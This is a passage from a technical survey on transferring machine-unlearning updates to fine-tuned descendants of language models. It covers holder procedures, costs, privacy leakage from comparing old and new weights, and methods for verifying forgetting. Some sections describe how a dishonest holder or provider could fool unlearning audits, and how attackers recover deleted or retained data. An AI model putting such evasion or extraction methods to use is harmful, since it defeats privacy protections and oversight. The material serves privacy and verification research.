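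If a model descends from several origins, the method merges their Fisher values by taking the largest at each position. For example, (4, 0.1) from one origin and (0.5, 3) from another become (4, 3). If the descendant's own values are (2, 2), the method shrinks both weights because both merged values are larger. Averaging would give (2.25, 1.55) and would not shrink the second weight, even though that weight matters a great deal for the second origin's data.

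Liu and colleagues removed whole classes from image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on a single forgotten class fell to 0%, and accuracy on the other classes averaged 94.53%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy on the other classes averaged only 79.49%. When they removed several classes at once, accuracy across both datasets averaged 1.07% on the forgotten classes and 84.77% on the rest. They measured accuracy on training images, where most of the original models scored nearly 100%, so the losses are larger than they look.

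The averages also hide big differences between models. In one TinyImageNet test, each new model learned classes beyond those its predecessor had learned. The table shows percentage accuracy on the retained classes after unlearning. Accuracy on the forgotten classes was 0% throughout.

| Architecture | Classes removed | Origin | Earlier descendant | Later descendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1 | 98.7 | 96.3 | 96.1 |
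| ResNet18 | 10 | 99.3 | 97.5 | 98.5 |
| DenseNet161 | 1 | 89.8 | 78.5 | 73.9 |
| DenseNet161 | 10 | 86.0 | 54.6 | 45.5 |

ResNet18's descendants lost little, but DenseNet161's lost far more than their origin did. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues found that performance stayed consistent as the number of generations grew, but the DenseNet161 results are a reason not to rely on that for every architecture. Liu and colleagues suggest that large final layers may be the cause, since DenseNet161's has 4.3 times as many parameters as ResNet18's. AlexNet, an older classifier with an even larger final layer, sometimes failed to forget. When it had to forget ten CIFAR-100 classes after fine-tuning, it still recognised 20.28% of the images from those classes.

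The method is very fast, partly because it changes only the final layer. Editing the later DenseNet161 descendant took about 4 seconds, compared with more than an hour to retrain everything up to that point. In a classifier, each class has its own row of weights in the final layer, so shrinking that row is an effective way to stop the model from predicting that class. As with Park and Cho's last-layer edit, the earlier layers may still recognise it. A language model's final layer has a row for each token, and the tokens in a person's employer or home town also appear in many unrelated sentences. The results are therefore weak evidence about removing a person from a chatbot.

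Liu and colleagues assume a trusted network in which everyone follows the procedure. They also describe a decentralised version that would suit a provider and its holders, in which the origin publishes its Fisher values and each descendant's owner computes the edit. The hospital would not need the forget set, but it would need suitable data to compute its own Fisher values. In the fine-tuning tests, the descendants had trained on the base model's classes as well as a few new ones, whereas the hospital has only medical conversations. A weight that matters for ordinary grammar but little for those conversations would have a small $F_l$, and the rule might shrink it almost to zero, so the hospital would have to include general text when computing $F_l$.

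### How far the comparison holds

A federated server has much more information and control than a company whose model anyone can download.

| What deletion may require | Federated server | Provider of downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing who has the copies | Knows its clients | Sees only the copies that holders publish and label |
| Knowing how the copies changed | Can store each client's updates | Usually has no history |
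| Further training on retained data | Can ask clients to take part | Depends on volunteers |
| Replacing the old model | Sends out a new global model | Can publish a new base, which holders may ignore |

Federated unlearning differs from transfer mainly in that the server can send out a new model. In the middle of a round, a client's copy is the global model plus a local change, just as a descendant is the base plus $\tau$. If the server issued a corrected model then, the client could add its local change to it, which would be the same calculation as transfer. But the client can instead train again from the new model, so mismatches don't build up. Good results in federated unlearning are therefore weak evidence that transfer would work on a chatbot that a hospital fine-tuned months ago and has changed several times since.

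The company's problem is simpler than federated unlearning in one respect, because the hospital never sends anything back to the company, whereas federated clients influence one another through the global model. The company can therefore unlearn its base without having to separate out the descendants' influence. The forget set can affect the hospital's $\tau$ only through the weights that fine-tuning started from, unless the hospital's own data also contains it.

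The precedent applies best to a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and keeps the weights. McKinney and colleagues had this arrangement in mind for K-FADE. Such a company knows every descendant, can store each one's training history, and can replace the models its customers use. It could test corrections in the style of FedEraser or pFedUL on each copy before resorting to a fixed update.

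For independent holders, the most useful idea is to repair the model after a crude edit. The hospital could keep its unpatched chatbot as a teacher and train the patched one to imitate it on medical questions, without the company's help or a forget set. The hospital would have to choose questions whose answers don't draw on the unwanted knowledge, and the repair might still reverse part of the update, as further fine-tuning can. FedEraser suggests a more precise correction, keeping the length of $u$ but recomputing its direction at the descendant's weights. That requires gradients on the forget set, so the company would have to do it for each copy that a holder was willing to share.

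## What must a downstream holder do, and what does the update reveal?

Once the company has published its update, the hospital has to identify the exact model its chatbot came from, add the update to the chatbot, and find every copy it has made of the chatbot. Adding the update takes only a few lines of code, but misidentifying the original model or missing a copy can leave the information in place.

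### The procedure

1. Identify the exact revision of the base model, and check whether any model between the base and the chatbot already contains the update. An update for another revision may fit poorly, and an overlooked patched ancestor leads to a double dose.
2. Recover the weights at full precision and in the base model's layout. In a quantised file, rounding can erase the update. In a file with reordered weights, the changes end up in the wrong places.
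3. Compute the update file's hash, a short code that changes if any byte of the file changes, and compare it with the one the company published. Otherwise the hospital could add a damaged file, or one that somebody has altered to plant a backdoor.
4. Add the update at several values of $\alpha$ and save each result as a new file. A hospital that simply uses the value recommended for the base may remove too little or damage its chatbot.
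5. Test whether the chatbot has forgotten, then test it on medical questions. Without both tests, the hospital could release a model that still answers questions about the person, or one that has become worse at its job.
6. Rebuild all quantised, merged and distilled copies from the patched chatbot. Copies made earlier still contain the information even if their parent has forgotten it.
7. Replace the published files, withdraw the old ones, and record the update and its dose on the model card. People will keep building on old files that stay online, and a later holder who finds no record may add the update again.

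### Where mistakes are likely

A holder often can't identify the base model from public records. The Hub's field for naming a base model is optional, and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that more than 60% of models there have no documented parent. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a simple program that extracted every model name from a model card still found the right base in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases.

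The modelDNA tool compares the weights themselves, reading 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of the whole file. It picked the right parent in all 13 test cases where the parent was among the candidates. Closely related revisions are harder to tell apart. A fine-tune can match both versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B, and the tool then reports a tie. The hospital would need its own training records to choose the correct update.

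The tool can also estimate the mixing weights of an undocumented merge. For one merge with a published recipe, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the weights to within 0.011. The hospital can use the estimated weights to work out the merge's dose if it knows which parents contained the update.

A hospital that has the base and $u$ can estimate the dose directly:

$$\hat d = \frac{(\theta_{\text{descendant}} - \theta_{\text{base}})^\top u}{\lVert u \rVert^2}.$$

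This estimate equals the true dose plus $\tau^\top u / \lVert u \rVert^2$, where $\tau$ is the change from fine-tuning alone. If $\tau$ and $u$ are nearly at right angles, an unpatched chatbot scores about 0 and a patched one about 1. Otherwise the estimate fails. For example, if $\tau$ and $u$ had equal length and the cosine of −0.92 that Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured for NPO, a patched chatbot would score 0.08 and look unpatched.

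File conversion can also cause problems. GGUF is a common format for running quantised models on ordinary computers. For Llama-family models, the converter reorders rows in the attention layers' query and key matrices. Bin Adil and Aamir had to reverse this reordering before they could compare weights, and a hospital that had only a GGUF file would have to do the same before adding $u$.

A matching hash proves only that the hospital has the file the company published. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a hash can't show that a model came from the procedure its maker describes, because nobody can repeat a training run bit for bit. The same applies to an unlearning update. The hospital should also get the hash through a separate channel, since an attacker who can replace the update file could replace a hash stored next to it.

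If the full update damages the hospital's chatbot, halving $\alpha$ may produce very little forgetting. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) examined models along the straight line from an original model to its unlearned version. The models behaved like the original for much of the way and showed strong forgetting only past a threshold. They also stopped reproducing text word for word before they lost the underlying knowledge, so the chatbot could pass a test of verbatim recall while it still has that knowledge. The paper did not test descendants, whose thresholds may be elsewhere.

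The result of a forgetting test can also depend on the language and script it uses. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, used English text to make a Llama 3 model forget TOFU authors. The model passed the forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi's own script. A hospital whose patients speak several languages should test in all of them.

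Some copies of the information are stored outside the model. Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer, and if the hospital's collection includes the Wikipedia article, the patched chatbot can still read it. Companies also reuse logs of old conversations as training data, as Cesarano and Monperrus describe. If those logs contain the old chatbot's answers about the person, the patched model could relearn the information in the next round of fine-tuning.

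### What it costs

For a model with 7 billion weights at 16-bit precision, the main options compare as follows. The memory figure assumes that the hospital trains all the weights with Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps two running averages for each weight.

| Option | Size of the update | What else the holder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Full update | 14 GB | Test data, but no training |
| Only the weights that K-FADE changed for hazardous biology | About 0.9 GB | Test data, but no training |
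| Adapter of rank 16 | 80 MB | Test data, but no training |
| Unlearning afresh | None | The forget set, a retain set, and a training run with at least 84 GB of memory |

A full update is about three times the size of a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, which takes up 4.4 GB. Sending it to 10,000 holders would take 140 terabytes of transfer, compared with 0.8 terabytes for the adapter. If the company publishes only the unlearned model, a hospital that didn't keep the base has to download both models, or 28 GB in total.

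These downloads all take few resources compared with a training run. Testing the transferred update probably takes more work, because every holder has to repeat it for every descendant, though no experiment has measured how much. Unlearning afresh needs the same tests and also requires the company to hand over the data that someone wanted deleted.

### Hosted models and independent holders

A company that keeps the weights of its customers' fine-tunes can follow the whole procedure itself, without sending anything out. Customers can't keep the old weights because they never had them.

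Customers of a hosted model may not notice the change either. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that hosts can alter a model without their customers' involvement. They cite GPT-4, whose accuracy at identifying prime numbers on one benchmark fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Users had no earlier version to return to. A host should therefore test each customer's task before switching to the patched model. Letting customers choose an older version would protect them from bad updates, but it would keep the deleted information available.

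Independent holders have to learn that an update exists and decide to use it. Han and Takahashi describe a similar choice for organisations, which can deploy, block or patch an unsafe fine-tune, often without knowing exactly how the supplier made it. For the hospital, patching takes work and carries some risk to its chatbot, while most of the benefit goes to somebody else.

Evidence from ordinary software suggests that many holders would be slow to act. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, studied 323 open-source projects that use pretrained models. The projects changed their models in 406 of 2,814 transitions between releases, a third as often as they changed software libraries, and tended to add models rather than replace them. The study didn't measure how many people would install a deletion update, and the company couldn't fully measure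 this either because it can't see private copies. A holder who installs the update can also keep the old weights.

### What a before-and-after comparison reveals

Anyone who has the base model can add $u$ to it and obtain the unlearned model. Publishing the update therefore lets them compare the model before and after the deletion, and the differences indicate what the company removed.

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a sum. Suppose a database publishes a total of 52, Alice deletes her number, and the total becomes 45. Anyone who saw both totals knows that her number was 7. The deletion still fully meets the retrain standard, which concerns only the new model, because the database would also have published 45 if Alice had never taken part. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) therefore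 treats limits on what a whole sequence of releases reveals as a separate guarantee.

Weights can be just as revealing in simple models. In linear regression, one step of gradient ascent on a single record changes the weights by a multiple of that record's inputs, so an update of (0.06, 0, 0.02) would show that the inputs were in the ratio 3:0:1. A language model's update is much harder to interpret, though *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes methods for inferring the classes of deleted data from a classifier's parameters.

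Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, measured how much deleted text an attacker could recover from two language models. They fine-tuned each model on a dataset, then fine-tuned the original pretrained model again on the same data with a tenth removed. The attacker knew the first half of each deleted passage, or the question for TOFU, and tried to recover the rest. The table shows the percentage of passages recovered exactly.

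| Deleted text | Model | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| BBC news | Llama-2-7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU authors | Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Biology papers | Llama-2-7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

An attacker could recover almost nothing from the new model alone, but could recover more by comparing it with the old model than by using the old model alone. On invented medical records, where the attacker knew details such as the patient's name and birth date, the share recovered rose from 14% with the old model to 21% with both.

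These models were fine-tuned on the deleted text recently, rather than pretrained on it years earlier among trillions of words, and the attacker already had part of each passage. In most of the Llama tests, the old base model also accounted for most of the leak, so anyone who kept it could extract that much without the update.

A provider would more likely publish an approximate update than retrain the base, and approximate updates leaked less. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, using the old model alone recovered 7% of the answers, and comparing it with models unlearned by six approximate methods recovered between 7.3% and 9%. Wu and colleagues found that the gain was smaller when unlearning had damaged the model more, so a less damaging method may make the comparison more informative. They compared only the models' outputs, but someone with $u$ also has the weights, which might reveal more.

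The Wikipedia article is already public, so revealing that somebody asked to have it forgotten may be more sensitive for the person in it than revealing the text. Revealing the text matters more when the records are private.

### What it reveals about everyone else

The comparison can also expose people who didn't ask for a deletion. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a database that publishes the median of 2, 4, 7, 9 and 10, which is 7. If Alice deletes her 9, the database publishes 4 under their rule for even-sized lists, and this reveals another person's value. They also prove that for one specially constructed task, a few deletions let an attacker reconstruct almost the whole dataset, even though a single answer could have protected everyone's privacy.

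One proposed guarantee is that deletions reveal nothing about the remaining data beyond what the original output and the deleted values already show. The sum meets this guarantee but would still let everyone work out Alice's number, so the guarantee doesn't protect the person who asked for the deletion.

In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) used image classifiers to test the risk to retained data. They retrained each model without 5% of its images, then tried to tell which of the other images had been in the training set. Random guessing would be right half the time.

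| Dataset and classifier | Old model only (%) | New model only (%) | Both models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ALLCNN | 82.2 | 83.3 | 91.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 84.2 | 85.8 | 93.9 |
| SVHN, ALLCNN | 68.7 | 69.6 | 82.2 |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 82.1 |

The comparison works because the models had memorised their training images. Their predictions for those images barely changed after the deletion, while predictions for unfamiliar images shifted more. All four classifiers scored 100% on their training images, which makes this an easy case for an attacker. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in a language model with 70 million parameters. The attack in that paper sorted texts into deleted, retained and never seen with an F1 score of up to 74%.

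The same mechanism could expose the hospital's own patients. If the chatbot memorised their records during fine-tuning, its answers about them might change less after the patch than its answers about strangers. Someone with both versions of the chatbot could then infer whose records the hospital had used. Nobody has tested this with a transferred update, but a hospital that has published its chatbot has reason to be careful about publishing a patched one.

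### Batching, noise and finished weights

The company could wait and combine many deletions in one update. If Alice and Bob leave the database together, comparing the totals before and after reveals only the sum of their numbers, although anyone who knows Bob's number can still work out Alice's. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen et al., 2020) tested an attack on a simple classifier. The attack's AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, was 0.972 for a single deleted record and 0.842 when 0.2% of the records were deleted together.

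Other results count against batching. Fu and colleagues found that larger forget sets made their attack more accurate, probably because the model's predictions changed more. Wu and colleagues found that the size of the forget set had little effect on text recovery. Batching also makes people wait. A holder who kept the old model can still query both versions about one person and compare the answers, however many others are in the batch.

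Adding random noise to $u$ would obscure the difference, but it also damages the model. In the earlier two-weight example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per weight raises the hospital's task loss by 0.10 on average, on top of the 0.20 from the update. Giving each holder a differently noised copy doesn't help much, because four holders can halve the noise by averaging their copies. When Wu and colleagues added enough noise during retraining to remove most of the attacker's advantage, the model was barely better on retained data than before fine-tuning.

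Formal privacy methods that add noise throughout training have a similar drawback. In experiments by Xue and colleagues, these methods made the attack roughly as accurate as guessing but lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 33 to 43 percentage points. Fu and colleagues got a better balance between privacy and accuracy from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They applied it while training the original model, so it can't protect a base model that people have already downloaded, and adding noise to the new model doesn't remove information from the downloaded one.

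The company could also keep $u$ secret and send out only finished weights, but a holder who has the old weights could subtract them from the new ones to get $\alpha u$, apart from rounding. Mixing in other training would make the subtraction less exact, but the two models' answers would still differ. When Wu and colleagues added up to ten times as much unrelated text as they had deleted, the attack became only slightly less effective.

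A host that never releases weights can hide more by limiting what its model returns. When Chen and colleagues showed attackers only a classifier's final label instead of its probabilities, the attackers' AUC fell from above 0.91 to between 0.45 and 0.55. Fu and colleagues' stronger attack still worked to some extent on labels alone, though its F1 score on CIFAR-10 fell from 63% to 53%. Limiting outputs doesn't restrict an independent holder, who can use the weights to compute every probability for both models.

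## How can a holder verify forgetting without the forget set?

After adding the update, the hospital wants to know whether its chatbot has forgotten the person in the Wikipedia article. The company has the passages needed for the test, but they are the data that someone asked it to delete, so it shouldn't send them to every holder. The hospital has the patched weights, but they may have memorised patient records, so it doesn't want to share them. If the hospital publishes its chatbot, the company can download it and run the test.

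Even keeping the passages is a risk. Newatia and colleagues distinguish the risk of storing someone's data from the risk of having trained a model on it, and say that both accumulate over time. They note that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets an organisation keep data temporarily to carry out the unlearning. A company that tested new descendants for years would have to keep the passages much longer.

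### Three claims

The hospital could claim any of three things about its chatbot:

1. It applied the update, so the new weights equal $\theta_{\text{descendant}} + \alpha u$.
2. The chatbot no longer produces the forgotten content.
3. The forgotten data no longer influences the chatbot, as the retrain standard demands.

None of these claims guarantees the next. A correctly patched chatbot can still answer questions about the person because of interference, and a chatbot that never answers them may still contain the information. The second claim can also be true without the first, for example if the hospital leaves the weights unchanged and blocks every answer that contains the person's name.

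An honest hospital can check the first claim by subtracting its old weights from the new ones, and needs outside help only with the other two. A company or regulator that doesn't trust the hospital needs evidence for all three.

### Why the final weights are not enough

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can prove the third claim from the final weights alone. Each training step uses the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have nearly the same average. Suppose that for one weight, a passage about the person has a gradient of 2 and another passage has a gradient of 4, which average 3. Two passages that aren't about the person could have gradients of 1 and 5, which also average 3 and would move the weight by the same amount. Someone who sees only the updated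 weight can't tell which pair the developer used.

The same problem affects training logs, which record the weights and data at each step. Thudi and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, then looked for batches without a chosen image that could replace the batches containing it. With 1,000 images per batch, the substitutes reproduced the recorded weights to within about $10^{-6}$. A dishonest developer could therefore present a log that omits the image without retraining.

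*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) disputes how serious this is. It finds that current forgeries are easy to detect because their gradients don't match closely enough. That helps a verifier who can check a complete log, but the hospital has no log of how the company trained the base model.

A holder can still use the weights to disprove forgetting, by getting the chatbot to reproduce the article. Failing to extract the article is much weaker evidence that the chatbot has forgotten it, because a different prompt or a little fine-tuning might recover it.

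Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer should instead show that its procedure removes the data's influence and that it carried out the procedure correctly. For transfer, a developer can show correct execution fairly easily because the procedure is only addition. But nobody has shown that adding $u$ removes the data's influence from a fine-tuned descendant.

An auditor also normally has no retrained model for comparison. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes replacing that comparison with a statistical independence test on the model's outputs. It proves that a model approximately matches a retrained one if it passes this test and its loss of performance stays within a limit.

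### Testing through an interface

An independent auditor could receive the passages from the company and query the hospital's chatbot without seeing its weights. The following test is an illustration with invented numbers:

1. The company gives the auditor 200 forgotten passages.
2. The auditor finds 200 passages that the model has never seen, matched to the first set by subject, length and style.
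3. The auditor sends all 400 to the chatbot in random order and receives the average loss per token on each.
4. The auditor compares the two groups and tells the company and the hospital only whether the chatbot passed.

If the losses within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is $0.5\sqrt{2/200} = 0.05$. The auditor divides the difference by the standard error to get $z$, and passes the chatbot if $z$ is between −2 and 2.

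| Chatbot | Forgotten passages | Unseen passages | $z$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2.40 | 3.10 | −14 | Fail |
| After a well-fitting update | 3.06 | 3.10 | −0.8 | Pass |
| After an excessive update | 6.00 | 3.10 | +58 | Fail |

As with TOFU's forget quality, a pass doesn't prove there is no difference. In the second row, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.14 to +0.06, so the chatbot may still predict the forgotten passages slightly better. Small tests are also too easy to pass. With three passages in each group, the standard error would be 0.41, and even the unpatched chatbot would have an expected $z$ of only −1.7. The auditor should therefore decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable and require the whole confidence interval to fall within that limit.

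Averages can also hide individual failures. Suppose the chatbot still has five of the 200 passages memorized almost perfectly, with a loss of 1.1 on each, and its losses on the other 195 are typical of unseen text. The average for the forgotten group falls by only 0.05 and $z$ is about −0.9, so the chatbot passes the test. To catch this, the auditor would have to look for individual losses far below those of the unseen passages.

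The unseen passages also need to be similar to the forgotten ones. If the forgotten passages come from old web pages and the unseen ones from recent news, the chatbot may predict the news less accurately because it covers newer events, and could then fail the test even if it had forgotten everything.

The test supports only the second claim, and only for the passages and type of query that the auditor used. The loss on the original wording is weak evidence of whether the chatbot can answer a question about the person. A dishonest hospital could also use a different model to answer the auditor.

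### When too much forgetting gives the data away

The excessive update in the third row would pass a one-sided test that fails a model only when its loss on the forgotten passages is too low. But the update makes those passages easy to identify. Anyone who suspects that a passage is in the forget set can query the chatbot and check whether the loss is above 4.5. If the losses follow a bell curve, this check catches more than 99% of the forgotten passages and flags only about 3 in 1,000 unseen ones. Someone who finds such a high loss can infer that the passage was once in the training data and that somebody wanted it removed.

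Access to the old model makes detection easier. Fu and colleagues' before-and-after attack on an image classifier trained on TinyImageNet had an F1 score of 96.5% for the forgotten images. The unlearning method had retrained the affected parts of the model, so it shouldn't have suppressed those images too much. They also cite earlier work that could not separate forgotten from unseen examples using the unlearned model's outputs alone. A well-fitting update may therefore hide the forget set from people who never had the old chatbot, but it may not hide it from the hospital, which does have the old chatbot.

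The hospital could use its old chatbot to guess which of the 400 passages in the audit belong to the forget set. The forgotten passages had an average loss of 2.40 before the update. If the hospital guesses that every passage with an old loss below 2.75 belongs to the forget set, it will be right about 76% of the time. If the auditor returns later with the same forgotten passages and a new set of unseen ones, the hospital can identify the forgotten ones by noting which passages appear in both audits.

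Even a pass-or-fail result leaks information if the hospital can request many audits. Suppose an audit covers one forgotten passage, and the hospital has a list of a million candidates. It could train a copy of its chatbot to memorise half of them and submit that copy. A fail would mean the forgotten passage is in that half. Each further audit halves the list again, so 20 audits would identify the passage.

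The auditor can reduce these leaks by limiting the number of audits and using the same 400 passages each time. But a hospital that has seen the passages can train its chatbot to pass the test on just those passages, so the test becomes less informative with each reuse.

### Substitutes for the real passages

The company could avoid exposing real people by giving holders substitute test items. Before training the base model, it would write passages about invented people and add a randomly chosen half to the training data. It would later unlearn that half along with the real forget set, and publish both halves. The hospital could then run the 400-passage test privately. The unseen half would be well matched to the other because the split was random.

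Planting has to happen before training, so it can't help with a base model that people have already downloaded. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) similarly criticizes existing checks because they usually alter examples before training and most cover only a small set chosen in advance. The result also applies to real people only if the update affects them in the same way as the invented people. A few planted passages may be easier to remove than information about a person who appears in many differently worded documents.

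A dishonest holder could train its model to fail on the published items and leave everything else intact. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) tries to prevent this in a related setting, where a data owner distrusts a company that hosts the model. The owner asks for the deletion of some "trigger" examples but tests the model on a separate "reaction" example, whose prediction depends on whether the triggers were in the training data. The host doesn't learn from the deletion request which example the owner will test.

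Federated learning has its own version of planted items. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *VeriFi*, let a departing client check whether the server has removed its data:

1. The client tells the server that it is leaving, and marks some of its data or model parameters.
2. It uploads a model that contains the marks.
3. The server unlearns the client's contribution.
4. The client downloads the global model for a few more rounds and checks how its performance on the marked data changes.

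When one client leaves, overall accuracy and loss may hardly change, since other clients have taught the model similar things. Gao and colleagues therefore use marks. One kind of mark is a backdoor, but this creates a security risk in the shared model. Their own methods instead select examples from the departing client's data on which the global model's performance is especially sensitive. They studied five verification methods and seven unlearning methods on images and audio.

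The client in VeriFi has an advantage over the company and the hospital because it holds both the forgotten data and a copy of the model. *PrivEraserVerify* (2026), a later federated method, criticises VeriFi for addressing neither efficiency nor privacy guarantees.

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a dishonest provider can pass checks based on planted items and checks that replay a training log. One of the paper's two methods of cheating passed both kinds of check. The other was faster, but planted items exposed it, and it could pass a replay only if the verifier tolerated small numerical errors.

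The paper's results are less alarming than its title, because the method that passed both checks preserved little measurable knowledge of the deleted data in the ordinary setting. The table shows F1 scores on the deleted CIFAR-10 images.

| Model | Score on deleted images |
|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 |
| Honestly retrained | 83.6 |
| Dishonest, passes both checks | 82.4 to 83.8 |
| Dishonest, exposed by planted items | 100.0 |

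The planted items exposed only the model that clearly remembered the images. These experiments concern image classifiers whose provider claims to have retrained them, so they show how someone might cheat on such checks, but not how reliable the checks would be for a patched chatbot.

### Running the test inside trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) uses Intel's version, SGX, to run unlearning on a machine that the data owner doesn't trust. In a process called remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement that includes a measurement of the code and data inside the protected area, and someone elsewhere can check the signature to confirm which program ran.

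Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, apply the idea to safety tests when the model's owner and the auditor don't trust each other. The model, the test code and the test data all enter the protected area, and the hardware attests the result for a public register. Applied to the hospital, an audit could work like this:

1. The company and the hospital agree on the test program and inspect its code.
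2. Each checks the attestation, then sends its part encrypted. The company sends the passages and the hospital sends the weights.
3. The program computes the 400 losses and deletes both inputs.
4. It publishes only the result, the hash of the weights and the hardware's signature.

The program could also support the first claim. If the hospital supplied its old weights and the company supplied $u$, the program could add them and publish the hash of the sum.

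The amount of computation is manageable. A language model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token it reads, so a model with 7 billion weights would need about $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ operations to read 400 passages of 500 tokens. A processor that sustained a trillion operations per second inside the protected area would take about 47 minutes. The protected area would also need enough memory to hold all the weights.

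Both sides have to trust the hardware's maker and the security of its design. *Proof of Unlearning* includes defences against rollback, in which the machine's owner restores an earlier state, but doesn't try to stop the owner from shutting the program down. The signed result leaks as much information as any other audit result, so the company would still have to limit how often the hospital could repeat the test.

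### Computing the result jointly

Secure two-party computation uses cryptography instead of the trusted hardware. The company and the hospital exchange masked numbers to compute the test result, and neither sees the other's input.

Suppose the hospital has a weight of 3, the company has an input of 5, and they need the product. Beforehand, they obtain random masks, say $a = 2$ and $b = 6$, and the product $c = 12$. Each number is split into two random parts, one for each side, so neither knows any of them. Using their parts, the two sides reveal only the differences $3 - 2 = 1$ and $5 - 6 = -1$. The product is then

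$$c + 1 \times b + (-1) \times a + 1 \times (-1) = 12 + 6 - 2 - 1 = 15.$$

Each side computes its own part of this sum, so even the product stays hidden until they combine the parts. Real protocols use numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so the revealed differences leak no information.

A language model needs billions of such products for every token. The two sides can reuse the masked weights, but sending 7 billion of them once takes 56 gigabytes at eight bytes each. They must also exchange masked activations at every layer, and operations other than sums and products need further messages. None of the verification systems described here uses this method, so how much computation and communication it would need for an unlearning audit is unknown.

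The result supports the second claim only for the weights the hospital enters. To stop the hospital from entering a specially prepared model, the company could require a commitment, a short code like a hash that fixes the weights without revealing them. The two sides would then have to check the weights against the commitment, which takes more computation.

### Proving that the hospital added the update

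A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about secret numbers is true without revealing the numbers. The hospital would publish cryptographic commitments to its old and new weights and prove that the new ones equal the old ones plus $\alpha u$. Anyone with the company's public $u$ could check this without seeing the chatbot's weights.

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel et al., 2022) describes the closest working system. A server proves that it trained a model on a committed dataset, ran an agreed unlearning procedure, and removed the deleted record from the dataset. In one test, the server trained a linear regression model on 100 examples with ten features each, then unlearned ten of the examples. One of the paper's unlearning procedures subtracts weight changes recorded during training, which is close to adding $u$.

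| Procedure | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Subtracting recorded changes | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Gradient ascent | 53 s | 20 s |

Subtraction is simple, but proving it took longer than proving gradient ascent because the server also had to prove that the recorded changes were genuine. The largest model in the main comparison was a neural network with four hidden neurons. Proving its training took 24 minutes and checking the proof took almost 7 minutes, on a server with 256 gigabytes of memory.

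*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) made the proofs much shorter. The system retrains the model and multiplies each example's error by a secret bit, which is 0 for deleted examples and 1 for the rest. The verifier doesn't learn which examples the developer deleted or how many. In a test on a network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs, one training step on 50 examples took 0.94 seconds to prove and 0.2 seconds to verify, and the proof was 192 bytes. Proving time is proportional to the number of steps, so 1,000 steps would take about 16 minutes.

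Wang and colleagues point out that earlier systems based on trusted hardware or zero-knowledge proofs don't prevent forged training logs, because the developer can still choose convenient batches. Their system selects batches with randomness that anyone can verify. It also flags examples whose gradients closely resemble those of the deleted data, but Wang and colleagues leave open what to do about these examples, which may belong to someone else. Proving the first claim doesn't raise the problem of forged batches, because adding $u$ involves no batches.

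These proofs can also support the third claim for a model retrained from scratch, because they cover all its training data, but a transferred update has no such training history to prove.

Scale is the main obstacle. Proof systems turn a computation into a list of simple equations, and Eisenhofer and colleagues' largest network needed 42 million of them. If the hospital's proof needed just one equation for each weight in its old and new models, it would need 14 billion. At the same speed, the proof would take more than five days and far more memory than Eisenhofer and colleagues' server had. Rounding each sum to a two-byte format would add more equations.

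Some commitment schemes preserve addition and could avoid most of this work. As a toy example, commit to two weights by multiplying the first by 5, the second by 7, and adding the results. The old weights (3, 4) give 43, the update (1, −2) gives −9, and the new weights (4, 2) give 34, which is 43 − 9. Anyone with $u$ can check the sum using only the commitments. Real schemes also hide the weights and make it impractical to find other weights with the same commitment. The hospital would have to store the sum without rounding. Nobody appears to have tried this with an unlearning update.

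| Method | Claim it can support for a patched chatbot | What the holder or provider must reveal | Scale or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's queries | No longer produces the content | The holder sees the passages | 400 queries in the example |
| Planted items | No longer produces the planted content | Nothing about the real passages | One test run, but planting must precede training |
| Trusted hardware | Applied the update; no longer produces the content | The result, if the hardware is secure | An estimated 47 minutes for 7 billion weights |
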